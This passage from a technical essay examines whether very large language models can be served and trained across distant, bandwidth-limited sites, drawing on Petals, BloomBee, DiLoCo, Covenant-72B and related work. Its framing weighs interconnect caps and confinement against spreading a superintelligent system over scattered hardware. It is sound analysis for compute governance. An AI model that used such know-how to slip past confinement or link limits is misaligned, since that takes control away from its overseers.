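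Tensor parallelism needs far more traffic because it requires two exchanges per layer. Expert parallelism, which spreads the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model over different chips, also needs far more, because each layer must send the token's vector to the chosen sub-networks and get their results back. The table compares the three methods for a model with 100 layers, vectors of 32,768 one-byte numbers and eight chosen sub-networks per layer. The links carry one gigabyte per second, and each message takes 50 milliseconds to arrive.

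| Method | Vectors sent per token | Data per token | Most tokens per second | Waiting time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, 20 stages | 1 per boundary | 32 kilobytes per boundary | 30,000 | 1 second |
| Tensor | about 200 | 6.6 megabytes | 150 | 10 seconds |
| Expert | up to 1,600 | 52 megabytes | 19 | 10 seconds |

The figure for expert parallelism is the worst case, in which all eight sub-networks are far away and each gets its own copy of the vector. Software can reduce the traffic by sending one copy to each site, but every layer still has to wait for the replies.

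Engineers therefore prefer pipelines across slow links. *FlexPipe* (2025) calls tensor parallelism impractical on ordinary networks, because the constant synchronisation can take up most of the running time. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) reports that in tests inside a server, a pipeline's transfers added less than 0.5% to the wait for the first token, even when the links ran at a fifth of their rated speed.

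### A ten-terabyte model on twenty servers

In a 2024 online discussion, one participant guessed that an ordinary data-centre connection of one gigabyte per second would be enough to link the servers running a very large model. Another checked this for a model that has 10 trillion one-byte weights, uses a quarter of those weights for each token, and has vectors of 32,768 one-byte numbers. The model takes up 10 terabytes, or 500 gigabytes on each of 20 servers with eight H100s each.

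The formula gives a limit of about 30,000 tokens per second for the link. The participant halved this to 15,000 because a real link would not be fully used all the time. Each token takes two operations for every weight it uses, or 5 trillion operations in total and 250 billion per server. At 15,000 tokens per second, each server does 3.75 quadrillion operations per second, roughly 20–25% of what its chips can do. The participant concluded that a link of one gigabyte per second was borderline but would probably work, and warned that a much sparser model might be harder to run this way.

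Current models are often much sparser. Kimi K2.5 uses about 3% of its weights for each token, and at that proportion the chips in the example would run at about 3% of their capacity. But the link would still carry 15,000 tokens per second, enough for up to 150 conversations at 100 tokens per second each. Idle chips matter much less to somebody who just wants the system to run than to a company that has to pay for them out of its sales.

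Newer hardware makes the split unnecessary, since a single Rubin rack could hold a model of this size twice over.

### One token per second

Latency is harder to deal with than bandwidth. Passing through twenty stages takes 19 hops, and the finished token needs one more hop back to the first stage before the model can start the next one. At 50 milliseconds per hop, a little more than a one-way trip across the Atlantic, each stream gets about one token per second. The servers also have to read their weights one after another, which adds up to 0.4 seconds. More bandwidth would hardly help because the vectors are so small.

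One token per second is slower than human speech. At that rate, a reasoning model that writes 100,000 tokens before it answers would need more than a day, compared with 17 minutes at 100 tokens per second.

The servers can still produce a lot of text in total if they work on many streams at once. They need about 15,000 streams in progress to reach 15,000 tokens per second. With fewer streams, some stages are idle part of the time. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) relates this idle time to the number of stages and the number of batches available to fill them.

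Each stream also needs memory for its cache, the intermediate values the model keeps for the text so far. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports that the cache of an internal model with a trillion weights takes about 200 megabytes for 1,000 tokens and 735 megabytes for 32,000. The 20 servers have 12.8 terabytes of memory, of which 2.8 terabytes are free once the larger model's weights are loaded. If that model needed no more cache than Moonshot's, the free memory would hold about 14,000 streams of 1,000 tokens each, or 3,800 of 32,000.

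With long texts, memory would run out well before bandwidth. At one token per second each, 3,800 streams send only 125 megabytes per second across each boundary, which a one-gigabit connection can carry. Reading long prompts adds traffic, because every token of the prompt also has to cross each boundary. A 32,000-token prompt produces about a gigabyte of traffic at each boundary, which takes eight seconds to send over that connection.

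The most effective way to reduce the delay is to use fewer stages or put them closer together. Two sites 50 milliseconds apart would add only a tenth of a second per token. The same model split across RTX 5090 gaming cards would need at least 313 of them just to hold its weights, and each token would spend about 16 seconds travelling between them. Over home connections that upload at 20 megabits per second, the whole group could produce at most 76 tokens per second.

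### Petals and its successors

The best-known test of these ideas is Petals, a system that lets volunteers run a language model together over the Internet. In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) used it to run BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, across 14 servers in Europe and North America. Most of the servers had gaming cards, and all had connections of 100 to 1,000 megabits per second. The system generated 0.83 tokens per second for one user.

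They also tried different network conditions in the laboratory. The table gives tokens per second for one user; the delays are round trips.

| Model and hardware | 1 gigabit per second, under 5 ms | 100 megabits per second, under 5 ms | 100 megabits per second, 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights), three T4 GPUs | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.57 |
| BLOOM, three A100 GPUs | 1.71 | 1.66 | 1.23 |
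| BLOOM, twelve unequal virtual servers | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.57 |

Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth made almost no difference. The longer delay added about 0.2 seconds per token in the first two rows, as expected from four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds: from the user to the first server, between the servers twice, and back to the user. With twelve servers, it added nearly a second, somewhat more than 13 such trips would take.

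The same three A100s generated 2.46 tokens per second when they were in one machine with fast links. A single GPU that loaded the weights from the computer's main memory as needed generated only 0.05. In this case, splitting the model over a fairly slow network halved the speed, while the obvious alternative for someone with one GPU reduced it by 98%.

Volunteers' machines also fail or disconnect. Each server keeps the cache for its own layers, so losing a server would normally mean starting the text again. Petals avoids this by having the user's computer keep a record of what it sent to each server, so a replacement can rebuild the missing cache. In a test with a smaller version of BLOOM, 1% of transfers failed. The usual method of starting again could not finish 1,024 tokens within an hour. Petals wrote 2.17 tokens per second, compared with 10.7 when nothing failed.

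Later work has improved on Petals mostly through better choices about which machine holds which layers. In *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models*, Sun, He and colleagues (2025) predict the time per token by adding up the round-trip delay and layer-processing time of every server on the route. In experiments and simulations, they report inference times 60–80% shorter than with Petals's own rules.

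In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also try to keep the number of stages small. They ran Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on seven gaming cards in separate data centres about 10 milliseconds apart. In their best case, the system handled 0.40 requests per second, compared with 0.11 for an earlier system, HexGen. Some of the researchers work for Gradient, a company that develops Parallax. The paper's latency figures are of little use, because it gives times for whole requests in tens of milliseconds, which can't be right for a model of this size.

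The most detailed measurements come from Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*. They first used Petals to run a 30-billion-weight LLaMA model on three RTX 5090s in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, with the model generating 32 texts at once. Moving data between the cards took 57% of the running time, compared with 18% when the same cards were in one data centre.

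The researchers' own system, BloomBee, splits the 32 texts into smaller batches so that a GPU can compute one batch while the network carries another. It also compresses the activations without losing any information, which cut the data per hop from 416 to 313 kilobytes. On links slowed to 20 megabits per second, BloomBee generated 67 tokens per second in total, or about two per text, which was 1.76 times as fast as Petals. This was roughly a third of the limit of about 190 tokens per second that the bandwidth formula gives for these links without compression.

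BloomBee can also store part of the cache in the computer's main memory. This freed enough GPU memory to fit the model on two cards instead of three. On the slowest links, the two-card setup was 21.6% faster than the three-card one because each token needed fewer hops between cards.

#### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding can reduce the delay for a single stream. A small model near the user guesses several possible continuations, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts three tokens per pass on average, generating the text takes a third as many trips through the pipeline. But the vectors for all the guesses, including those the large model will reject, have to cross every link.

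Chen and colleagues calculate when this is worthwhile. Suppose *B* streams share a link, each pass checks *N* guessed tokens, the model accepts *a* of them on average, each vector takes *D* bytes, and each hop takes *t* seconds. Leaving out computing time, the method saves time if the bandwidth is more than

*B* × (*N* − *a*) × *D* / ((*a* − 1) × *t*).

With 16 guesses, three accepted tokens, 32-kilobyte vectors and 50 milliseconds per hop, one stream needs about 4.3 megabytes (34 megabits) per second. A thousand streams in one batch would need 4.3 gigabytes per second. A split system could therefore speed up a few urgent texts considerably, but not thousands at once. BloomBee discards unpromising guesses before they cross the link, but still switched guessing off in all the tests with slowed-down links.

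#### How far these results carry over

These experiments all used models much smaller than 10 terabytes. Petals's largest model had 176 billion weights, and BloomBee's main tests used models of up to 65 billion. *PipeAxes* (2026) tests pipelines over links of 100 to 1,000 megabits per second, using models of 8 to 32 billion weights.

Larger models should need less bandwidth relative to their computation, at least if they use all their weights for each token. Doubling the length of the vectors doubles the data that crosses the link but roughly quadruples the weights in each layer, so the chips do about twice as much computation for each byte they send. This probably helps explain why Borzunov and colleagues found that models with more than 50 billion weights run efficiently over the Internet. Sparse models, which use only some of their weights for each token, need more bandwidth relative to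 their computation, as in the 20-server example.

### Splitting one request between data centres

Companies have a different reason to use slow links for inference. Reading a prompt and writing an answer suit different chips, because reading takes a lot of arithmetic while writing depends mostly on memory speed. A company could read long prompts in one data centre and write the answers in another, but it would have to send the cache from the first to the second.

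*Prefill-as-a-Service* estimates how this would work for Moonshot's trillion-weight model. One cluster has 32 H200 GPUs, the other has 64 slower H20s, and a link of about 100 gigabits per second connects them. If the system sends only the longer prompts to the H200s, traffic over the link averages 13 gigabits per second. The researchers predict 54% more output than from 96 H20s, or about 15% more at equal cost. They measured the speed of each part but calculated the total output with a model of the whole system.

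Results like this depend heavily on the design of the AI model. At 32,000 tokens, a server running MiniMax-M2.5 produces cache data at about 60 gigabits per second. A server running MiMo-V2-Flash produces less than 5, because most of that model's layers look back only a limited distance in the text. *PDD* (2026) reports that with less suitable models, sending the cache between data centres took 1 to 20 seconds and made up most of the total response time. The links typically carried less than 20 gigabits per second.

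Both clusters in such a system need a complete copy of the weights, so the method doesn't help owners whose sites are too small to hold one. But it gives developers a commercial reason to design models that send less data, and a superintelligent system built on the same principles would be easier to spread across separate sites.

### Many copies exchanging text

If each site can hold a complete copy of the model, an operator can avoid most of these problems by running separate copies that exchange text messages. A token sent as a number in the model's vocabulary takes about two bytes, compared with 32 kilobytes for its activations in the earlier example, so messages sent this way need about 16,000 times less bandwidth. The copies also don't have to wait for a message at every token, so each can run at full speed. An interconnect cap that lets a model's answers out would also let its copies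 exchange messages.

Copies of the same model could also send each other their caches. The cache for a 32,000-token text is 735 megabytes, which takes less than a second to send at one gigabyte per second, or about five minutes over the home connection. The receiving copy could then continue exactly where the sender stopped, without needing a summary.

Each copy of the 10-terabyte model needs at least 16 servers with eight H100s each, or about half a Rubin rack. An owner of smaller sites would have to either split the model across sites or run complete copies of a smaller one.

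In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence, and the distinction helps show what each choice would lose. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or individual. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

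A model split across distant sites gives essentially the same answers, but more slowly. At one token per second, it might fail Bostrom's requirement that a quality superintelligence be at least as fast as a person. Smaller models that each fit at one site would be fast, and the owner could run many of them. Whether they could match the large model depends on how much a group can do that its members can't do alone.

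### When a group of agents does better than one

In experiments with current AI models, groups of agents do better than a single agent on some tasks and worse on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT, compared single agents with several kinds of groups, using the same tools and a similar amount of computing for each. On questions about company finances, where agents can work on different parts of a problem separately, a group with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, where each step changes what the agent can do next, every kind of group scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

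The researchers also found that groups gained little, or even lost, once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks by itself. With a fixed token budget, the more tokens agents use on messages, the fewer they have left for the problem. An owner with plenty of hardware would not face such a tight limit, so the losses might be smaller.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that a group of Claude agents scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on its own research test. But the groups used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and the amount of text the agents produced explained most of the differences in scores on a related test. The result is evidence that more computing helps and that groups are a convenient way to use it, but it doesn't show how much working as a group helps by itself.

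Copies can help even without talking to each other, if somebody can check their answers. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues tested a model on real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts, and automatic tests could identify many of the successful fixes. On mathematics problems without an automatic check, picking the most common answer stopped improving results after a few hundred attempts, although the correct answer was often among the others.

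### Thinking that does not divide

Extra copies do little to speed up a long chain of dependent steps. If a fifth of a project has to happen in sequence, then by Amdahl's law no number of copies can finish it more than five times faster than one copy could. A mathematical proof may have many independent lemmas, but copies working on later steps might have to wait until one copy has found the main idea.

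Some problems also require a single model to consider many details together. Suppose two copies each read half of the records from a failed experiment and exchange summaries. If the explanation depends on two readings, one in each half, that look unimportant separately, each copy may leave its reading out. Sending all the records would avoid this, but then each copy would have to read everything, which saves no time and may be more than a small model can handle.

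The hardest case is a problem that no member of the group can solve. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the Internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from several strong young players. The group played much better than most of its members would have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves.

These limits matter most for an owner who can run only the smaller model. If each site can hold a complete superintelligent system, one copy can do the parts of a task that can't be divided while the others work on the rest. An owner without such a site could still use many small copies for the routine work and send the few hardest questions to a large model split across several sites. At one token per second, the large model would take just under three hours to produce a 10,000-token answer.

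## Training one model across clusters with limited bandwidth

In ordinary data parallelism, replicas have to share their gradients at every step. A model with 100 billion weights and two bytes per gradient produces 200 gigabytes of gradients, which two sites would need 1,600 seconds to exchange over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the chips take ten seconds to compute each step, they would spend more than 99% of their time waiting.

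Adding sites increases the traffic. In the usual method, which passes data around a ring of *n* sites, each site sends data equal to 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the full set of gradients. This multiple is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight.

A 400-gigabit-per-second leased line would carry the same 200 gigabytes in four seconds, so a company with good fibre could train this model across two sites in nearly the ordinary way. Anyone without such a connection needs a training method that sends less data between sites.

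### Training alone and then averaging

DiLoCo lets the replicas drift apart for a while before it brings them back together. One round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for *H* steps and exchanges nothing with the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with and sends the difference.
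4. The sites average these differences.
5. An outer optimiser, a rule for turning the average into an update, adjusts the shared weights.
6. Every site takes the new shared weights and begins the next round.

Suppose two sites start with a weight of 1.00, and after *H* steps one has 0.90 and the other 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Plain averaging would make the new weight 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also uses momentum, a running total *v* that carries over part of the earlier updates. In its simplest form, with Δ for the average difference and *θ* for the shared weight, the rule is

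*v* ← *μv* + Δ, then *θ* ← *θ* − *ηv*.

With *μ* = 0.9 and *η* = 0.8, the first round gives *v* = 0.08 and a weight of 0.936. If the average difference in the next round is 0.05, *v* becomes 0.122 and the weight falls to 0.838. The weight moves further in the second round despite the smaller difference, because both rounds pushed it in the same direction. DiLoCo's developers used a variant called Nesterov momentum, which worked better than plain averaging in their tests.

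With *H* = 500, the sites in the 100-billion-weight example exchange 200 gigabytes once every 500 steps, so the average transfer time falls from 1,600 seconds per step to 3.2.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, tested the method with eight workers and *H* = 500. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each point in a text, so lower is better. Their main model, with 150 million weights, reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism using the same amount of data and computation. A single worker that took eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but needed eight times as long.

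Model quality fell only slowly as the workers communicated less. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%. Adding workers helped less and less. Perplexity fell from 15.18 with four workers to 15.02 with eight, and only to 14.96 with 64.

These experiments were small even for 2023, since the largest model had 400 million weights. The main runs also started from a model already trained for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way, although starting from scratch made perplexity only about 0.1 worse. The experiments measured how often the workers communicated, but not how long they took over a slow link.

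### Smaller updates, sent in the background

The wait averages 3.2 seconds per step, but it comes as one long pause at the end of each round. If a step takes ten seconds, the sites train for 5,000 seconds and then wait 1,600. With shorter steps, the pause takes up a larger share of each round. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three clusters training a 100-billion-weight model with one-second steps, four bytes per number and a one-gigabit link. The clusters would train for about eight minutes and then exchange data for 71 minutes.

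The simplest remedy is to use fewer bits per number. At four bits, the update in the two-site example shrinks from 200 gigabytes to 50, and the average transfer time falls to 0.8 seconds per step. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, tested this on a model with two billion weights. Rounding from 16 bits to four raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.09%, but rounding to two bits raised it by 32%, which ruined the model.

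#### Sending one number in 64

A site can reduce the data it sends much further by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later, which is called error feedback. Suppose a site sends only changes above 0.5, and one weight changes by 0.3 in each round. In the first round, the site sends nothing for that weight but saves the 0.3. In the second round, it adds the saved 0.3 to the new change and sends the total, 0.6. Without error feedback, these small changes would never reach the other sites.

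Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used a method of this kind, called SparseLoCo, in *Covenant-72B*. It divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest values in each block. Each value takes two bits, and its position in the block takes 12. A block therefore needs 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 it would take at 32 bits per number. Each site saves whatever the compression leaves out. If *e* is this saved remainder and Δ is the new difference, the site sends a compressed version of 0.95*e* + Δ.

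Two bits per value failed in the Google test but worked here, probably because error feedback eventually sends what the rounding loses. The method's developers wanted stronger compression because methods like DiLoCo still send a full-size update in each round, which can be a bottleneck even between data centres (*Communication Efficient LLM Pre-training with SparseLoCo*).

#### Avoiding the pause

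Streaming DiLoCo, a later version from the same Google researchers, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times. This makes each transfer smaller without changing the total traffic. In the running example, the sites would exchange one of 25 fragments every 20 steps, and each fragment would take two gigabytes at four bits per number.

The chips can also keep computing while a fragment crosses the one-gigabit link. The transfer takes 16 seconds, so the sites can compute another step or two before it finishes and apply the update slightly late. According to the Google team, a delay of only a few steps changes the model's quality very little. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) describes a longer delay, in which the sites average one round's updates while they compute the next round.

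Both methods still make every site wait for the slowest one, which Decoupled DiLoCo avoids. Each site trains continuously and reports its progress to a central program, which can run on ordinary CPUs. When a fragment is due, the program waits briefly for slower sites, then collects it from whichever sites are ready. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text since their last update. If a site breaks down, it misses some updates and catches up later, while the others continue training.

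### Results on larger models

The table lists the main tests. "Ordinary training" means a similar run in which the replicas share gradients at every step.

| Run | Weights | Separate groups of chips | Links between groups | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (2023) | 150 million | 8 | Not timed | Perplexity 15.02 against 15.30 |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 | Internet | No matched run |
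| DiLoCoX (2025) | 107 billion | 20 servers | 1 gigabit per second, emulated | Loss 4.20 against 3.90 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 9 billion | 8 | Bandwidth needs simulated | Text score 68.0 against 67.8, image score 55.3 against 56.2 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo across the US (2026) | 12 billion | 8, in four regions | 2–5 gigabits per second | Speed only |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 | Internet | No matched run |

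The evidence on quality is strongest for models of up to about ten billion weights. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Zachary Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo's disadvantage against ordinary training shrinks as models grow. The Google team saw a similar pattern with more training text. Its two-billion-weight model scored slightly below one trained the ordinary way after 26 billion tokens (54.4 against 55.1 on text) and slightly above it after 1.3 trillion (64.9 against 64.5).

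Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) got much worse results in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* They trained a chatbot with 550 million weights, once with DiLoCo and once with ordinary training. The DiLoCo version was somewhat worse after the main stage of training and far worse after the later stages, which teach a model to hold a conversation. It scored 24.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, which is about what guessing would give. The ordinary version scored 33.0%. Switching the DiLoCo version to ordinary training for the later stages did not help. They suggest that the replicas had developed incompatible internal representations, which averaging could not reconcile.

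The Google team disputes this as a general conclusion. It gave three models with five billion weights the same later training and found no such collapse. The Decoupled DiLoCo model scored lower than the ordinary one on MMLU-Pro (18.6 against 21.4) but higher on school mathematics problems (35.4 against 23.8). The small chatbot was already behind before its later training began, and DiLoCo is known to do worse on small models, so that model and its settings probably explain the failure better than the method does. But neither experiment included the long reinforcement learning that current reasoning models receive.

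#### The run across American data centres

The Google team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains. Training ran at about the same speed as it did with all the chips in one place. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a bandwidth of 2 to 5 gigabits per second and says that ordinary synchronisation would have been more than 20 times slower.

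The paper itself calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning an ordinary run would have reserved more bandwidth. It also gives no quality score for this model. The widely quoted figures of 198 gigabits per second for ordinary training and 0.84 for Decoupled DiLoCo come from a simulation of a smaller model trained across eight data centres with one-second steps.

Another experiment in the same paper matters more for chips already in use. The researchers combined two generations of Google's TPUs, so that the slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest, and added random variations in speed. With a short grace period, the model did about as well as one trained by making every group wait. Without the grace period, the average score on image tests fell from about 37 to 26. An owner of both old and new chips could therefore use them together, at least if the chips within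 each group matched.

#### What DiLoCoX's 357-fold speed-up means

DiLoCoX is the largest of these experiments by number of weights. Qi and colleagues report that it trained a 107-billion-weight model 357 times faster than ordinary training, with "negligible" harm to quality, though the claims about speed and quality both need qualifying.

The 357-fold figure compares two methods on the same one-gigabit link. Ordinary training processed 10.4 tokens per second, and DiLoCoX processed 3,728. The paper's conclusion describes this as a comparison with a centralised cluster, but a cluster with fast links would have been much faster than either. At 3,728 tokens per second, training on a trillion tokens would take eight and a half years. By a rough calculation, the 160 GPUs were running at about 5% of their peak arithmetic speed.

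The loss of 4.20 against 3.90 is also substantial, equivalent to about 35% higher perplexity. The test lasted only 4,000 steps on a small collection of Wikipedia articles, so the gap might or might not have narrowed in a full run. Leaving out the compression reduced the loss to 4.02 but cut the speed by more than two thirds. The experiment shows that the method can run at this size, but it is poor evidence that the resulting model would be as good.

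### Covenant-72B

The largest completed training run over ordinary Internet connections is Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI and its research partners described in March 2026. The run trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join the training run without approval, through a blockchain that rewarded useful work. A checking program tested whether participants' updates improved the model on small samples of text. It also compared the improvement on a participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text, which helped catch people who copied someone else's update.

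Each participant trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by the start-up Prime Intellect, the figure was about 82%, with a model one-seventh the size.

The bandwidth figures for Covenant-72B seem inconsistent with its reported communication time of 70 seconds. Lidin and colleagues assume that each participant could download at 500 megabits per second and upload at 110. At those speeds, uploading one compressed update of about two gigabytes would take 143 seconds, and downloading 19 others would take another ten minutes. The reported time would make more sense if the speeds were in megabytes rather than megabits, or applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs. Even at the stated speeds, the chips would have been computing about 60% of the time, so the run would still have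 been practical.

The model's quality is harder to judge, because nobody trained a matching version in a single data centre. The table compares it with two conventionally trained models of similar size and two earlier models trained over the Internet.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 82.9 |
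| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 84.3 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 63.7 |

Covenant-72B did much better than the earlier Internet runs. Its similar performance to the conventional models is less impressive than it looks, because LLaMA-2 came out in 2023 and developers have since learned to choose better training text. After further training as a chatbot, Covenant-72B also scored well below K2 on school mathematics (63.9 against 79.0), though above it on harder competition problems (26.3 against 19.1). The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* describes it as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024, but perhaps a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

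The run used "ordinary Internet connections", but every participant needed a server with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, which costs several hundred thousand dollars. The participants exchanged their updates through a commercial storage service run by Cloudflare, so they didn't have to connect to one another directly, but the run depended on that company.

### When no site can hold the model

In all the runs in these comparisons, each site holds a complete copy of the model. As the defender of confinement objected in 2023, this approach doesn't help an owner whose sites are too small to hold a complete copy.

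Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, not counting activations. A model with 10 trillion weights would need 160 terabytes, which is the memory of 2,000 H100s or about eight Rubin racks. An owner with four sites of 500 H100s each could not use DiLoCo for this model, because DiLoCo needs a full replica at each site and all four sites together would hold only one.

DiLoCoX divides the model into pipeline stages, so no single GPU has to hold all of it. But its experiment slowed only the traffic between replicas of the model, and the stages within each replica still had fast links to one another.

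#### Pipelines across sites

The owner of the four sites could put consecutive stages of one replica at different sites. For every token, each site would then send an activation vector to the next site and receive a gradient vector of the same size back. With vectors of 32,768 numbers at two bytes each, that is about 66 kilobytes per token in each direction.

If one training step processes four million tokens, each boundary carries 262 gigabytes in each direction. Sharing the gradients of all 10 trillion weights would take 20 terabytes, so the pipeline needs much less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism. But DiLoCo with *H* = 500 and four-bit numbers would average only 10 gigabytes per step, so splitting a replica takes about 26 times as much bandwidth as linking complete replicas with DiLoCo.

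Whether this is too much depends on the owner's network connections. To train the model on 100 trillion tokens in a month, as in NVIDIA's example, the pipeline has to process about 39 million tokens per second. Each boundary would need 2.5 terabytes per second in each direction, or 51 leased lines of 400 gigabits per second. A large company could probably arrange that between a few sites. On a connection of one gigabit per second, the same training would take more than 1,600 years. Latency matters much less than bandwidth, as it does for other kinds of training.

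#### Compressing what passes between stages

Activations are harder to compress than weight updates. If a site rounds off part of an update, it can save the remainder and add it to the next update, because both updates apply to the same weights. The next activation usually comes from a different piece of text, so adding an old remainder to it would make no sense. Errors in activations also pass through every later layer.

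The best-known early system for this kind of training is SWARM, which Max Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023. Several machines can serve each stage, and the system sends each piece of work to one that is available and fast. If a machine fails, the system reroutes the work, and it can move machines to a stage that is falling behind. The researchers trained a language model on cheap GPUs with connections slower than 200 megabits per second. The model's layers shared weights, so it had about one billion distinct weights instead of the roughly 13 billion it would have had without sharing.

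In 2025, researchers at the start-up Pluralis reported much stronger compression, which cut the traffic between stages by up to 99%. Their method restricts the vectors passed between stages to a small set of directions from the beginning of training, so a later stage can reconstruct them from far fewer numbers. They reported training models of up to eight billion weights over connections as slow as 80 megabits per second, with about the same loss as in a data centre.

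If that result holds for much larger models, it would remove most of the disadvantage of pipelines, and the example would need one leased line instead of 51. But the model in the experiment didn't need a pipeline, because its eight billion weights fit easily on one server. The largest models have more than a hundred times as many. In their 2025 review of the field, Kryś and colleagues listed as an open question whether pipeline and tensor parallelism could achieve savings like DiLoCo's, and that question is still mostly open for models too large for any one site.

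### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. The model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Developers use it after the main training on text to teach language models to reason.

Writing the answers is inference. It usually takes most of the computation and is easy to split across sites. A distant worker needs a copy of the weights and a list of problems, and it sends back only text and scores, which even a home connection can carry.

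The weights are the larger transfer, because the workers need new ones as training proceeds. A model with 32 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 64 gigabytes, which takes about 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits per second. During the download, the workers can keep generating answers with slightly old weights, and the trainer can train on those answers as long as the delay is short.

In 2025, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion weights. Volunteers' machines around the world generated answers for the training, and a central group of GPUs updated the weights. The company reported small improvements in mathematics and programming.

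Those improvements are doubtful. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they add that the cause may have been a general problem with this kind of training rather than the scattered hardware. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, on 512 H200 GPUs in a single cluster. Simple arithmetic shows that the approach needs little bandwidth, but INTELLECT-2 is weak evidence that it produces better models.

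Reinforcement learning also requires a model that has already been trained, and one site, or several with good links between them, still has to hold the full training state. An owner of scattered chips could more realistically use this approach to improve a system after obtaining its weights than train one from scratch.

### A few large sites or many small ones

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two situations that people often confuse. They use "distributed training" to mean one company combining a few of its own data centres, and "decentralised training" to mean many people contributing machines to a network that nobody fully controls. Both can use methods such as DiLoCo, but their hardware differs enormously.

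Leading companies already train single models across several data centres. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5, although neither has published the distances between the sites. They do it mainly because several medium-sized electricity supplies are easier to obtain than one enormous one. To connect the sites, they can lease lines or use dark fibre, the large amount of optical cable already in the ground but unused.

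Epoch AI calculated in October 2025 that a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run, which uses a hundred times the power of a 100-megawatt data centre, across about two dozen sites linked by thousands of kilometres of fibre. Nobody has built such a network, but the calculation assumed links that a large company could buy. The arithmetic for ordinary data parallelism also supports the general point, since a hundred leased lines between two sites could carry the gradients of a 10-trillion-weight model in four seconds.

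#### How far behind the Internet runs are

Training runs over ordinary Internet connections are still far smaller than those for frontier models. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶, or about 1,000 times as many. That is the largest public estimate for a frontier model, and newer models may well have used more.

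In a second analysis from 2025, Epoch AI found that the computing power used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold per year, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years. But small projects can grow quickly because they start from almost nothing, so the higher rate will probably be hard to sustain. Kryś and colleagues reported in 2025 that start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million and aimed to train models as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year. Covenant-72B, published a few months after that deadline, was comparable to models from 2023.

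Enough hardware exists for a much larger run. Covenant-72B used at most about 160 B200s, assuming each participant supplied the required minimum of eight. Based on Epoch AI's data, a thousand times as many would be about 6% of the computing power held outside the five largest owners. The difficulty is persuading the owners to take part and making good use of so many participants.

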